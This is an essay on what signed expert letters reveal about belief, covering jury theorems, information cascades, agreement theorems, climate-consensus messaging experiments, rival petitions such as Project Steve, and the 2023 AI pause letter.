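Not every early signer was a lasting admirer of Altman either. Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, was among the early signers of the 2023 staff letter. In April 2025, when a group of former employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit, he added a three-page declaration calling Altman a person of low integrity and accusing him of lying to staff about his part in agreements that barred departing employees for life from criticising the company (Fortune, 2025). Such declarations are normally made under penalty of perjury, so Markov's is better evidence of what he believed in 2025 than the staff letter is of what he believed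 in 2023. He had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor, where attacking Altman was less risky than it would have been at OpenAI. The agreements became public only in 2024, so he may have been sincere when he signed each document.

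## When agreement is evidence of truth and when it is copying

If all 200 members who signed "The standard test does not work" meant it, readers know what the signers believe, but not whether they are right. Readers can't tell from the newsletter page whether the list reflects 200 trials of the test or only one. Each signer may have run her own trial and got bad results, or one signer may have run a trial and the other 199 taken her word for it.

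### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when people judge independently. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each member has the same probability of picking the right one, which is above one half, and one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Condorcet showed, in what is now called his jury theorem, that the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100 percent.

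Suppose each judge has a probability q of 70 percent of being right, independently of the others. With three judges, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. The majority is right about 92 percent of the time with eleven judges and more than 99.99 percent of the time with 101.

Judges may not be independent even if they don't influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who vote in secret can still go wrong together, because they share evidence, training and ways of thinking. Suppose 101 judges learned their trade from the same textbook. There is an 80 percent chance that the book is sound on the question, in which case each judge is right 80 percent of the time. If the book is misleading, each is right only 30 percent of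 the time. Each judge is therefore right 70 percent of the time overall. The majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, and adding another thousand judges wouldn't help, because the majority nearly always fails when the book is misleading.

The philosopher Franz Dietrich (2008) argues that no reading of the theorem justifies both of its conditions, independence and competence, at once. Competence means that each judge is more often right than wrong. We can treat the judges in the example as independent only if we hold the textbook fixed. But if the fixed textbook is the misleading one, the judges are no longer competent.

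Direct influence can do similar damage. Suppose each of 100 members copies the association's chair half the time and otherwise judges independently. Everyone's own judgment, including the chair's, is right 70 percent of the time. The majority then nearly always sides with the chair, so it is right only about as often as the chair alone. If the members copy the chair only one time in five, the majority is right about 96 percent of the time. A large group can therefore tolerate some copying, but too much can cancel the benefit of consulting the other members.

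The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a test detects faults. A letter saying that a test should be banned also makes a value judgment, and philosophers disagree over whether such judgments can be correct.

### Information cascades

Unlike Condorcet's judges, visitors to a public poll often see each other's votes, and copying can then be a sensible choice for each of them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies people who decide one after another and see the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

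Suppose the association's members take turns endorsing or rejecting the statement that the test doesn't work. Before any evidence comes in, the statement is equally likely to be true or false. Each member has run a private trial that points to the right answer with probability q. Nobody cares about fitting in, and a member whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first member follows her own trial.
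2. The second member can work out what the first one's trial showed. If his own trial agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have endorsed the statement, the third member endorses it too, even if her own trial went the other way. Her result cancels the first member's, and the second member's endorsement tips the balance.
4. The fourth member knows that the third would have endorsed the statement in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the position she was in, and he endorses it as well. So does everyone after him.

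This is an information cascade. If the first two members disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third member chooses as if she were first.

The chance that the group settles on the right answer follows from what can happen with each pair. Both members choose correctly if the first member's trial is right and the second member either has a right result or gets lucky with the coin:

q × [q + (1 − q)/2] = q(1 + q)/2.

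They disagree if their trials conflict and the coin goes against the first member's choice. This can happen with either of them holding the right result, so its probability is

2 × q(1 − q)/2 = q(1 − q).

Let P be the chance of ending in a correct cascade. Either the first pair starts one, or the pair disagrees and the next pair faces the same chance P:

P = q(1 + q)/2 + q(1 − q)P.

Solving for P gives

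P = q(1 + q) / (2(1 − q + q²)).

When q is 0.7, P is 1.19/1.58, or about 75 percent. The other 25 percent of the time, everyone settles on the wrong answer. A cascade starts after two and a half decisions on average, and the chance that ten members decide without starting one is only 4 in 10,000.

| One member alone is right | Majority of 3 independent members | Majority of 101 independent members | Long public sequence |
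|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 98% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | over 99.99% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.99% | 94% |

In every row, a long line of people deciding in public does slightly worse than three people deciding in private.

If the first 100 members all endorse the statement, an outsider who took this for 100 independent trials would be practically certain that the test is worthless. The correct odds that it is worthless are only about 3 to 1, and they would be the same after 10,000 endorsements. Hiding the names wouldn't prevent this, because members only need to know how far one side is ahead, and everyone follows once it leads by two.

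A cascade is easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public result slightly less reliable than one member's own trial can be enough to make people use their own evidence again, however many have joined the cascade. Conformity based on fear, by contrast, becomes harder to break as more people conform. Occasional public results also correct mistaken cascades. When each member's own trial is right 75 percent of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81 percent without any public results. It rises to 86 percent with an average of one public result per thousand people, and to 98 percent with ten.

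Who goes first can matter a great deal. Suppose the first member is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent. The second member trusts her result slightly more than his own, so he copies her, as does everyone after him, and the whole group is right 71 percent of the time. If she is right only 69 percent of the time, the second member follows his own result, so the third can combine three results and is right 78 percent of the time. An organiser who puts the field's leading expert at the top of a list may attract more signatures, but each may be weaker evidence about the question.

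The model fits some public votes better than it fits letters. Visitors to a letter see who signed but not who decided against it, so they can't tell whether signers outnumber refusers by two or trail them by fifty. The yes-or-no choice also matters, because if members could state any probability, even small differences in their answers would reveal something about their evidence. In models that allow this, the group usually finds the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes a range of outcomes, in which people who watch each other may combine their information efficiently or stop learning completely.

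In laboratory tests, people copy less than the model predicts. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had students take turns privately drawing a ball from the same urn and guessing aloud which of two urns it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could have. But Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 such experiments and found that participants usually stuck to their own signal when they would have done better to follow the others. On average, they abandoned it only if the odds that it was wrong were above two to one. They earned less as a result, but their guesses revealed more to later participants about what they had seen.

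### What ideal reasoners would learn from a tally

In a cascade, each person acts once and never hears what the others think of her choice. A group can learn much more if it publishes a tally, lets everyone reconsider and then publishes a new one. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* where perfect reasoners would end up. If two of them start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

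He illustrates this with a coin that may be bent. Ann and Ben both start by thinking that every degree of bend is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads and says the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Ben gets tails and says it is 1/3. If they know that each has tossed once, each can tell from the other's answer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann says 60 percent. Then she would say 60 percent whatever private evidence she had within C. The probability given C alone is an average over these cases, so it must also be 60 percent. If it were also common knowledge that Ben says 40 percent, the same argument would give 40 percent. But they started with the same probabilities, so the probability given C can't be both 60 and 40 percent.

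Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make Ann and Ben agree. Aumann gives a small example that can be told with four boxes. A ball is equally likely to be in any of them, and boxes 1 and 4 are red. Ann learns only whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two. Ben learns only whether it is in box 4. The ball is actually in box 1, so Ann gives "the ball is in a red box" a probability of 1/2, and Ben gives it 1/3.

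Ann and Ben each know the other's answer. Ann knows that the ball isn't in box 4, so she can tell that Ben says 1/3. Ben knows that Ann says 1/2 whichever pair of boxes she was told about. They still disagree because Ben can't tell whether Ann knows his answer. As far as he knows, the ball could be in box 3. Ann would then have to consider that it might be in box 4, in which case Ben would be certain that the box was red.

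Now Ben announces "1/3", which publicly rules out box 4. If the ball were in box 3, Ann would now know it and change her answer to 0. She repeats "1/2", and from this unchanged answer Ben learns that the ball is in box 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2.

*We Can't DisagreeForever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. It also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any given number of rounds before one of them changes theirs. They are still learning from each other during those rounds, though an onlooker might think they are being stubborn.

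Even then, they may agree on a worse answer than their combined evidence would support. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum post about the paper, contrasts exchanging probabilities with pooling all their information. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin and Ben sees another, and the claim is that the coins match. Both say 50 percent whatever they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If Ben's coin were slightly bent, for instance, Ann's probability would depend on what she saw, and Ben could work out what that was from her answer.

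Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page's *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (1983; journal version 1986) extends Aumann's theorem to tallies, which combine many people's answers into one number. The result covers a class of summary figures that includes the average. When people start from the same probabilities and the average of their current probabilities is common knowledge, their current probabilities must all be the same. If the average is not yet common knowledge, repeatedly publishing it and letting them revise leads to agreement in a finite number of steps.

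The effect can be large. Suppose 300 people each toss the bent coin once, in private, and publish their average probability of heads, which is 60 percent. Those who saw heads said 2/3 and those who saw tails said 1/3, so an average of 60 percent means that 240 of them saw heads. Everyone should now move to about 80 percent, because the 300 tosses together are much stronger evidence than any single toss. If they had all watched the same toss land heads, they would all have said 2/3 and learned nothing from the published average.

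A count of signatures is a weaker signal than an average of members' probabilities. Suppose members sign whenever they think a claim is more likely than not, and it is common knowledge that each member's evidence supports either 60 or 90 percent. Everyone signs, and the full count is common knowledge, but some members remain at 60 percent and others at 90. Publishing their average probability would reveal how many had the stronger evidence. The probability reacts on LessWrong could therefore teach readers more than a list of names, though they round everyone's estimate. McKelvey and Page's theorem doesn't extend to every figure that people might report. *Common Knowledge with Monotone Statistics* (Bergin, 2001) shows that common knowledge of a combined figure need not make the individual figures behind it equal. *Consensus and common knowledge of an aggregate of decisions* (Ménager, 2008)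 proves a result similar to McKelvey and Page's in a more general setting.

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested the process on people. Participants started with private information, acted, saw a published summary of everyone's actions, and acted again. Their behaviour roughly followed the theory, but they pooled their information only partly and less efficiently than perfect reasoners would have.

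Real communities break most of the theorem's assumptions. Their members may have started with different probabilities, and Aumann acknowledges that persistent disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence of this. They may also suspect each other of biased reasoning. Aumann assumes that people report honestly and trust each other's reports, but signers may have money or a job at stake. The theorem also requires people to know what kinds of evidence the others could have. If Ann and Ben don't know how many tosses the other has made, "2/3" could rest on one toss or many, and Ann may give her own tosses more weight. Koessler explains that in the standard theory, people also know every logical consequence of what they know. Delays are less of a problem, because Gonczarowski and Moses prove an agreement theorem for their revised definition of common knowledge, which allows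 for delays.

### When people want to match each other

The discussion so far has assumed that people care only about being right. Members of a profession may also want to give answers close to their colleagues'. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that such people rely too heavily on information everyone has seen, because it helps them predict each other's answers.

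Suppose members estimate what percentage of faulty products the standard test misses. Each has run a private trial with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The newsletter then publishes an estimate with a typical error of 20 points. A member who cared only about accuracy would weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the squared error, so she would give her own trial 80 percent of the weight and the newsletter 20 percent.

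But suppose matching the average answer matters three times as much to her as being accurate. If the others give the newsletter a weight of w, her own best weight works out at

0.2 + 0.6w.

If the others use a weight of 20 percent, she should use 32 percent. They reason the same way, so the weight keeps rising until it reaches 50 percent, where her best weight equals theirs. The typical error of each answer is then 11.2 points. It would have been 8.9 with a weight of 20 percent, and it was 10 before the newsletter came out, so the answers are now worse even though everyone has more information.

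Lars Svensson (2006) replied that the model usually favours publication. Making a published figure more precise can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as that figure, which means the figure's typical error is almost three times that of private information. He also found that if the newsletter's estimate were as good as one member's trial, publishing it would always be better than publishing nothing. In the example, the typical error would fall from 10 to 8.2 points, although members would still give the newsletter 80 percent of the weight when 50 percent would be best.

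Svensson's reply is persuasive for a tally of independent judgments, which should easily be more accurate than one person's own evidence. It is less persuasive for a tally that grew through copying. In the cascade where each trial was right 70 percent of the time, the final count was right only 75 percent of the time. Morris and Shin also assume that matching others has no value to the group, but critics who plan to speak up together need to coordinate.

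### Experiments on votes and estimates

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether people copy earlier votes on a social news site. Over five months, they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no added vote. An added upvote made the first person to see the comment 32 percent more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. After an added downvote, other users tended to correct the score, and the final average did not differ clearly from that of comments with no added vote.

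The site didn't sort comments by score, so the upvote could not have worked by moving a comment up the page. The effect appeared in comments on politics and business but not in those on economics and general news. An upvote on that site could mean approval or agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether users changed their minds about what the comments claimed.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger (2017) ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got partly opposite results. One added upvote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average but had no such effect on comments. One added downvote lowered post scores by 5 percent and comment scores by 37 percent. Reddit ranks content by votes, so some of this may reflect lost visibility rather than copying. In both experiments a single early vote could have a lasting effect, but the kind of vote that had this effect differed.

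Votes can't be checked against a correct answer, so other researchers have used factual questions. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures and the length of a border. The students answered each question five times, and between answers some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Those who saw the average or the estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average estimate did not become clearly more accurate. This pattern is close to what critics of endorsement statements, including some on LessWrong, mean by groupthink.

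A simple identity helps to explain what happened:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 120 and 150. Their average is 105. After seeing each other's answers, they guess 95, 100, 110 and 115. The average is still 105, so the group as a whole is no more accurate, but a reader who sees the second set of answers would reasonably think it was much surer. The individual answers, however, are much closer to the truth. Simon Farrell (2011) pointed out that in the Zurich data, too, social influence had helped individuals even where it had not helped the crowd.

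Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that seeing other people's answers can also make a crowd's estimate more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, 1,360 people made estimates online and revised them twice. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' answers. These groups' average estimates improved because people with poor estimates tended to revise them more than people with good ones.

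Suppose the truth is again 100 and the guesses are 90, 95, 105 and 230, with an average of 130. If everyone moves halfway towards 130, the average stays at 130. If only the person who said 230 moves halfway, the average falls to 117.5.

In other groups, one person was connected to everyone else. These groups moved towards the central person's estimate, so they became more accurate only if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer. In 2019 Becker, Centola and Ethan Porter repeated the experiment with separate groups of Democrats and Republicans, who answered factual questions on politically charged subjects. Both sides became more accurate and their answers moved closer together, though neither side saw the other's answers.

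Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four earlier experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They concluded that the benefit depends on how the initial estimates are distributed as well as on how central the most influential people are. For example, when most people's first guesses are too low and a few are far too high, a well-placed person can pull the group towards the truth or away from it.

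These participants were estimating quantities that researchers could look up, and most had no reason to defend their first answer. In a dispute about a future risk, someone with a poor estimate can't discover the error by checking, and if she has already signed a statement under her own name, she may find her estimate harder to revise than an anonymous guess. An open letter that newspapers report under the names of its two most famous signers also resembles the groups with one person at the centre more than the groups where everyone had the same number of contacts. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that people may do better when early decisions stay hidden for a while, which is why some polls conceal the tally until voting closes.

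## How outsiders respond to a list of expert names

Members of the association can run the standard test themselves, but a factory manager who buys it probably can't. If he reads in a newspaper that 200 specialists have signed a statement against the test, he has to judge the claim by who signed and how many. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes this as a shortcut, in which people with little reason to study a question closely assume that the experts are probably right if they agree.

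The shortcut is less reliable if the signers copied each other, which the manager is even less able to detect than the members are. He also may not know how many specialists there are, or whether the signers know anything about this kind of test. Much of the research on how people use the shortcut concerns climate change, where scientists agree almost unanimously but the public often doesn't realise it.

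### The gateway belief model

In a typical experiment, researchers tell people that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed a model of how people respond. In this model, people first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. This "gateway" belief makes them more likely to believe that the climate is changing and that humans are causing it, and it makes them worry more. These changes in turn make them more supportive of public action.

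The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw a version of the message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and an eleventh, the control group, read unrelated news stories. Everyone answered the same climate questions before and after. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

The later steps were much weaker. For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and belief that humans cause it rose by 0.15. Multiplying the effects along all the links in the model gives about half a point of extra support for action from a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement.

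Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, doubted that the study had shown even that much. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he points out that the published table of changes in belief, worry and support combined people who saw the message with people who didn't. He separated them and compared the two groups' answers at the end of the survey. Worry and support for action each differed by 2.5 points, and belief that climate change is happening differed by 1.3. Chance could easily explain all three differences.

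The original team replied that he should have compared how much each person changed. People start with very different views on climate change, and subtracting their first answers removes much of that variation. On this comparison, worry and belief in human causation rose more among people who saw the message. The average changes in support for action and in belief that climate change is happening were still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

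Kahan was right that the published figures didn't support the conclusion readers would draw from them. But his own comparison can't rule out a small effect. The margin of error on the difference in support was about 4.5 points either way, so a real gain of half a point would have been too small to detect.

### Larger experiments

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. To disguise its purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving laws and the Apple Watch, and told participants that the 97 percent message was a media statement picked at random.

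In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people on six continents. The table gives both sets of results as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
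| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message ranks above 68 percent of those who didn't when d is 0.47, 54 percent when d is 0.10, and 51 percent when d is 0.02. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

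A message about expert agreement clearly changes what people think experts believe, but it changes their own beliefs only a little and their support for action hardly at all. In the American replication, support rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the message and by 0.03 among those who didn't. In the 27 countries, the evidence leaned weakly against any effect on support. Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, similarly found a smaller effect on personal belief than on perceived agreement.

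The columns may differ partly because the two groups started with different estimates. Participants in the 27 countries already guessed on average that about 85 percent of climate scientists agreed, while the Americans guessed 67 percent and so had more to learn. The international sample was also unrepresentative, since more than two thirds of its members had a university degree and four fifths lived in towns or cities.

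Support for action probably changes least because the message doesn't mention any action. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a fuel tax.

Some participants may just repeat the number they have read. In the 2015 study, nearly a third of those who saw the message then estimated exactly 97 percent. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the message still reduced misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97 is attributed to memory or a wish to please the researchers. People who answered 97 also said they found the message more persuasive than others did, and they changed their own beliefs slightly more.

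The order of the steps is harder to establish. The researchers chose at random who saw the message, so they can say that it caused the small changes in belief. But the people whose estimate of scientific agreement rose a lot were not chosen at random, and they may simply have been more open to changing their minds about everything in the survey. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found the pattern the model predicts in beliefs about both genetically modified food and climate change. Their result makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of one team's methods, but the same doubt about the order of the steps applies.

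It is also unclear whether the changes last. Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which people who saw a consensus message became more convinced that humans cause climate change, but the gain was no longer detectable six months later.

### Who counts as an expert

Kahan also objects more broadly that people's identities govern how they receive news of a consensus. He and two colleagues found that Americans were much more likely to regard a scientist with elite credentials as an expert if the scientist's position fitted their cultural values, as UPI (2010) reported. On this account, both sides of a dispute respect experts but disagree about who the experts are, so telling them about a consensus could drive them further apart.

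The larger experiments mostly count against that last prediction. In the American replication, conservatives raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than liberals did. In the 27 countries, right-leaning participants and those with little trust in climate scientists also raised their estimates more. These groups had started with lower estimates, so they had more room to raise them.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people find it less threatening to admit that most climate scientists believe something than to give up their own view. Their data fit this, because conservatives did not reliably change their personal beliefs more than liberals did. A few studies have found that the message backfires in particular groups, such as politically sophisticated Republicans and Americans with strong free-market views. Some of the same researchers did not replicate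 the free-market result in a larger sample.

However, a signed letter may be closer to Kahan's experiment than to these. A reader can go through a list of names and discount signers who work for a company with something to gain, campaigned for a party the reader opposes or retired years ago, whereas a figure for a whole profession, such as "97 percent of climate scientists", gives the reader no particular person to dismiss. The factory manager might discount the 200 names in this way if he has just bought a ten-year supply of the test.

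### Rival lists

Opponents of a scientific consensus can also publish names. The Oregon Petition, launched in 1998, collected signatures from Americans who rejected the claim that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. Its organisers accepted signers with a degree in science or a related field, whether or not they had worked on the climate. Millions of people qualify, so the list can be very long even if only a small fraction sign.

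Two opposing lists can be about the same length even when most of a profession agrees. Suppose 9,700 of its 10,000 members accept a claim and 300 reject it. Most of those who accept it see no need to say so, and only 3 percent, or 291 people, sign a letter in its favour. The dissenters feel ignored, and 90 percent of them, or 270 people, sign a letter against it. An outsider who sees only the two totals will think the profession is almost evenly split. As in the tally equation, each total is only a minimum for the number of people who hold that view, so an outsider can learn little about which side is larger by comparing them.

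Experiments support this effect on readers, though they have mostly tested misleading claims rather than rival lists. A consensus message persuades less when someone contests it, and a competing claim can cancel its effect. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two online studies with 207 and 755 American participants. Misinformation about the causes of climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with lower support for action. Warning people about a misleading claim before they see it can preserve some of the consensus message's effect.

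Critics of evolution have used the same method. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, keeps a list called "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" and cites it as evidence that scientists widely dispute evolution. The Science Creative Quarterly's *PROJECT STEVE* quotes the statement, in which signers say they are sceptical that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life and call for a careful examination of the evidence. A biologist could agree with that and still accept that species evolved from common ancestors, so the number of signers doesn't show how many reject evolution.

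In 2003 the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a parody: a list of scientists who support evolution, open only to those named Steve. NCSE's *Project Steve* (2016) explains that signers need a doctorate and that variants such as Stephanie, Esteban and the Finnish Tapani also count. The name honours the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. About 1 percent of Americans have such a name, so NCSE estimates that each signer represents about 100 potential signers. The list reached 1,400 names in October 2016.

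NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* reports that in April 2012 Project Steve had 1,202 signatories, while the Discovery Institute's list had 840 people of any name. If about 1 percent of scientists have a qualifying name, the Steves correspond to about 120,000 scientists. This estimate is rough because it assumes that scientists called Mary or Ahmed would sign as readily as those called Steve, who may have joined partly because the joke was about them. If the share were 2 percent, the total would be about 60,000.

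The comparison is still informative despite these objections because the gap is so large. If the two groups were the same size, scientists who accept evolution would have to be about 140 times as likely to sign as those who doubt it, or about 70 times if 2 percent of scientists are Steves. Doubters may well be afraid to sign, but it is hard to believe that fear alone makes that much difference.

Restricting the list to Steves works because a first name has almost nothing to do with what someone thinks of evolution. The list shows how many names even a small part of a profession can supply, so 840 names no longer look impressive once readers know how many people could have signed. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen biologists would be better than either list for estimating what percentage of biologists accept evolution.

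Readers also need to know what the signers work on. In February 2006, 54 percent of the Steves worked in biology, or 61 percent counting related fields such as medicine and forestry. The other list's signers included Bob Davidson, a retired professor of kidney medicine. NCSE's *Project Steve* (2005) reports that he had since left that list.

### One expert from each side

Outsiders often learn about an expert letter from a news article that quotes one signer and one critic. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how such paired quotes affect readers. Some participants saw only a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side, while others also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues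 on which they were divided.

According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read comments from experts on each side along with the exact numbers were about a third less likely to believe that there was a consensus than people who saw only the numbers. Both groups had the same numbers, so the comments must have made the difference. If 97 out of 100 experts agree and an article quotes one from each side, readers see a ratio of 97 to 3 in the count but one to one in the quotations.

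Koehler had climate change in mind, but his studies used economic questions and film reviews, according to the University of Waterloo, where he works. This makes it harder to attribute the result to politics, since few people see a film critic's opinion as a threat to their identity. However, he measured what people thought the experts believed, and the climate experiments suggest that any effect on people's own beliefs would be smaller.

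Journalists may be able to limit the damage. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a later experiment in which people gave less weight to a climate change denier if they had also read a statement stressing the broad agreement among experts. Perhaps a sentence explaining what the numbers mean helps more than the numbers alone.

### From climate to AI

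A brief search of preprints found no experiment that measures how people's views change after they see an expert statement on AI risk or evidence that experts disagree about it, though some may exist. For now, the climate results are only an analogy, and AI differs from climate change in ways that matter here.

Most importantly, AI risk has no 97 percent consensus to report. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes prominent AI researchers as having dramatically different views on how dangerous building AGI would be. In the 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88 percent of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis. It did no better than the original at changing people's beliefs, worry or support for action. They suggest that 88 percent may be too low to persuade, although participants had also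 guessed that figure fairly accurately beforehand. An honest summary of expert opinion on AI risk would report much more disagreement than that.

Many members of the public may not need persuading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40 percent agreed. The voter poll took place two months after the statement came out, so it can't show whether those voters would have agreed without the signers' influence.

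Party loyalty may be less of an obstacle than for climate change, since the Annenberg survey found that concern about AI crosses party lines. But people can still argue over who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Someone who is worried can say that these experts haven't studied the problem, and someone who isn't can reply that safety researchers were already worried when they entered the field.

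## Public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026: wording, signers and effects

Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can sign the same statement if its wording is broad enough, but readers learn less from the signatures as the wording gets broader. Since 2023, public statements on AI risk have ranged from a letter with a long list of demands to a single sentence with none, and each attracted a different set of signers.

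### How much a text can say and still collect names

Suppose 700 of a profession's 1,000 members think AI could cause a catastrophe. Of these, 400 also want governments to prepare ways to slow its development, and 150 of the 400 want a halt now. If everyone signs whatever they agree with, a letter about the danger gets 700 names, one that also calls for the preparations gets 400, and one that calls for a halt gets 150. The first letter doesn't show how many signers want a halt, and people who read only the third may think hardly anyone sees a danger.

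Vague wording can attract more signers, but the public count doesn't show how each of them read the letter. If the letter asks governments to "act on the danger", all 700 may sign, most of them with research funding in mind. A reader who takes "act" to mean a halt will then overestimate support for one by 550 people.

Softer wording can also lose signers. Yudkowsky called the first of the AI letters a step in the right direction, according to *On the FLI open letter*, but he didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. Organisers also often care more about particular names than about the total, so they might prefer to drop a clause that puts off a single chief executive than one that puts off a thousand students.

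### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first AI letter to attract worldwide attention. Musk signed it a few months before he announced xAI. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The institute also listed seven things that AI governance should include, among them watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually "replace us".

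The institute's staff wrote the text with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signers saw it only when someone asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at launch, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI.

Some of the early signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter were false. The institute explains in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter leaked before its planned release and that some people maliciously added others' names. It says all published signatures now go through e-mail verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. These checks may explain why the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, although one early study had put the total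 above 50,000 within two months of publication.

That study, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), was by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who asked early signers why they had signed. They e-mailed the first hundred signers who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signer from MIT. They sent 143 e-mails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signers in person or remotely.

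Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought both the request and its reasons were wrong. Another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

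These people signed the letter because they all thought companies were developing AI too fast and wanted someone to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to draw attention to the risks but expected change to come from regulators rather than signatures. James Koppel, one of the few whose main fear was extinction, would have done a lot to convince even one person to take AI risk more seriously.

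The tally equation separates signers who agree with a text from those who don't. Here, that split depends on which part of the text is meant. Nearly everyone in the study thought AI development was moving too fast, but many signed without believing in a six-month pause. The tally is therefore weak evidence of how many people believed in the pause, though readers of the letter could easily have taken the signatures that way. MIT News quotes Will Knight of Wired, who took from the study that relatively few signers worried about AI "posing a looming threat to humanity".

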